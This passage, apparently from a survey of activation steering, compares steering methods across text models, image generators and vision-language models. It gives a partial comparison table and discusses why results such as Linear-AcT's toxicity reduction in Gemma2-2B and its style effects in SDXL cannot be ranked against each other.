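|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text models | Pairs can differ in a few words, but length and style may differ too | One or more layers, at some or all tokens | Word probabilities, classifiers, judge models | The effect varies between inputs and can reverse | A written instruction |
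| Image generators | Prompts can differ in one phrase with the same starting noise, but the rest of the picture may change | Latent code, h-space, attention outputs or transformer blocks | CLIP, detectors, FID, human raters | Other features change, or intermediate states are missing | Naming the concept in the prompt, or a negative prompt to remove it |
| VLMs | Picture and wording both need to match, and image damage or printed text can leak in | Vision encoder, image tokens or language model | CHAIR, POPE, refusal rates | Shorter captions, general caution or over-refusal | An instruction, or for captions an unsteered model held to the same length |

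Effect sizes on these different metrics can't be ranked against each other. Linear-AcT reduced toxicity in Gemma2-2B by a factor of 7.5 and increased the share of SDXL images with a given style by a factor of about 8. These numbers don't show that it works equally well in both models, because toxic text was already rare and the style is easy to draw.

The tests of adding a concept are more alike. At full strength, 87% of Gemma2-2B's sentences contained the concept and 95% of SDXL's pictures had the style. But the tests used different concepts, and a language model judged the sentences while CLIP judged the pictures. Those differences could easily explain the eight-point gap.

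Researchers can compare two methods on the same test in a language model or an image model, then check whether the same method does better in the other kind of model. LinEAS beats Linear-AcT in most of the language-model tests and in the human ratings of images. MidSteer switches the horse concept without also switching the motorcycle concept in both Llama-2 and SDXL. These results show that some improvements carry over from one kind of model to the other, but not that the concepts are equally linear in both. None of these experiments includes a VLM that answers questions about pictures, so the evidence for VLMs comes from separate studies.
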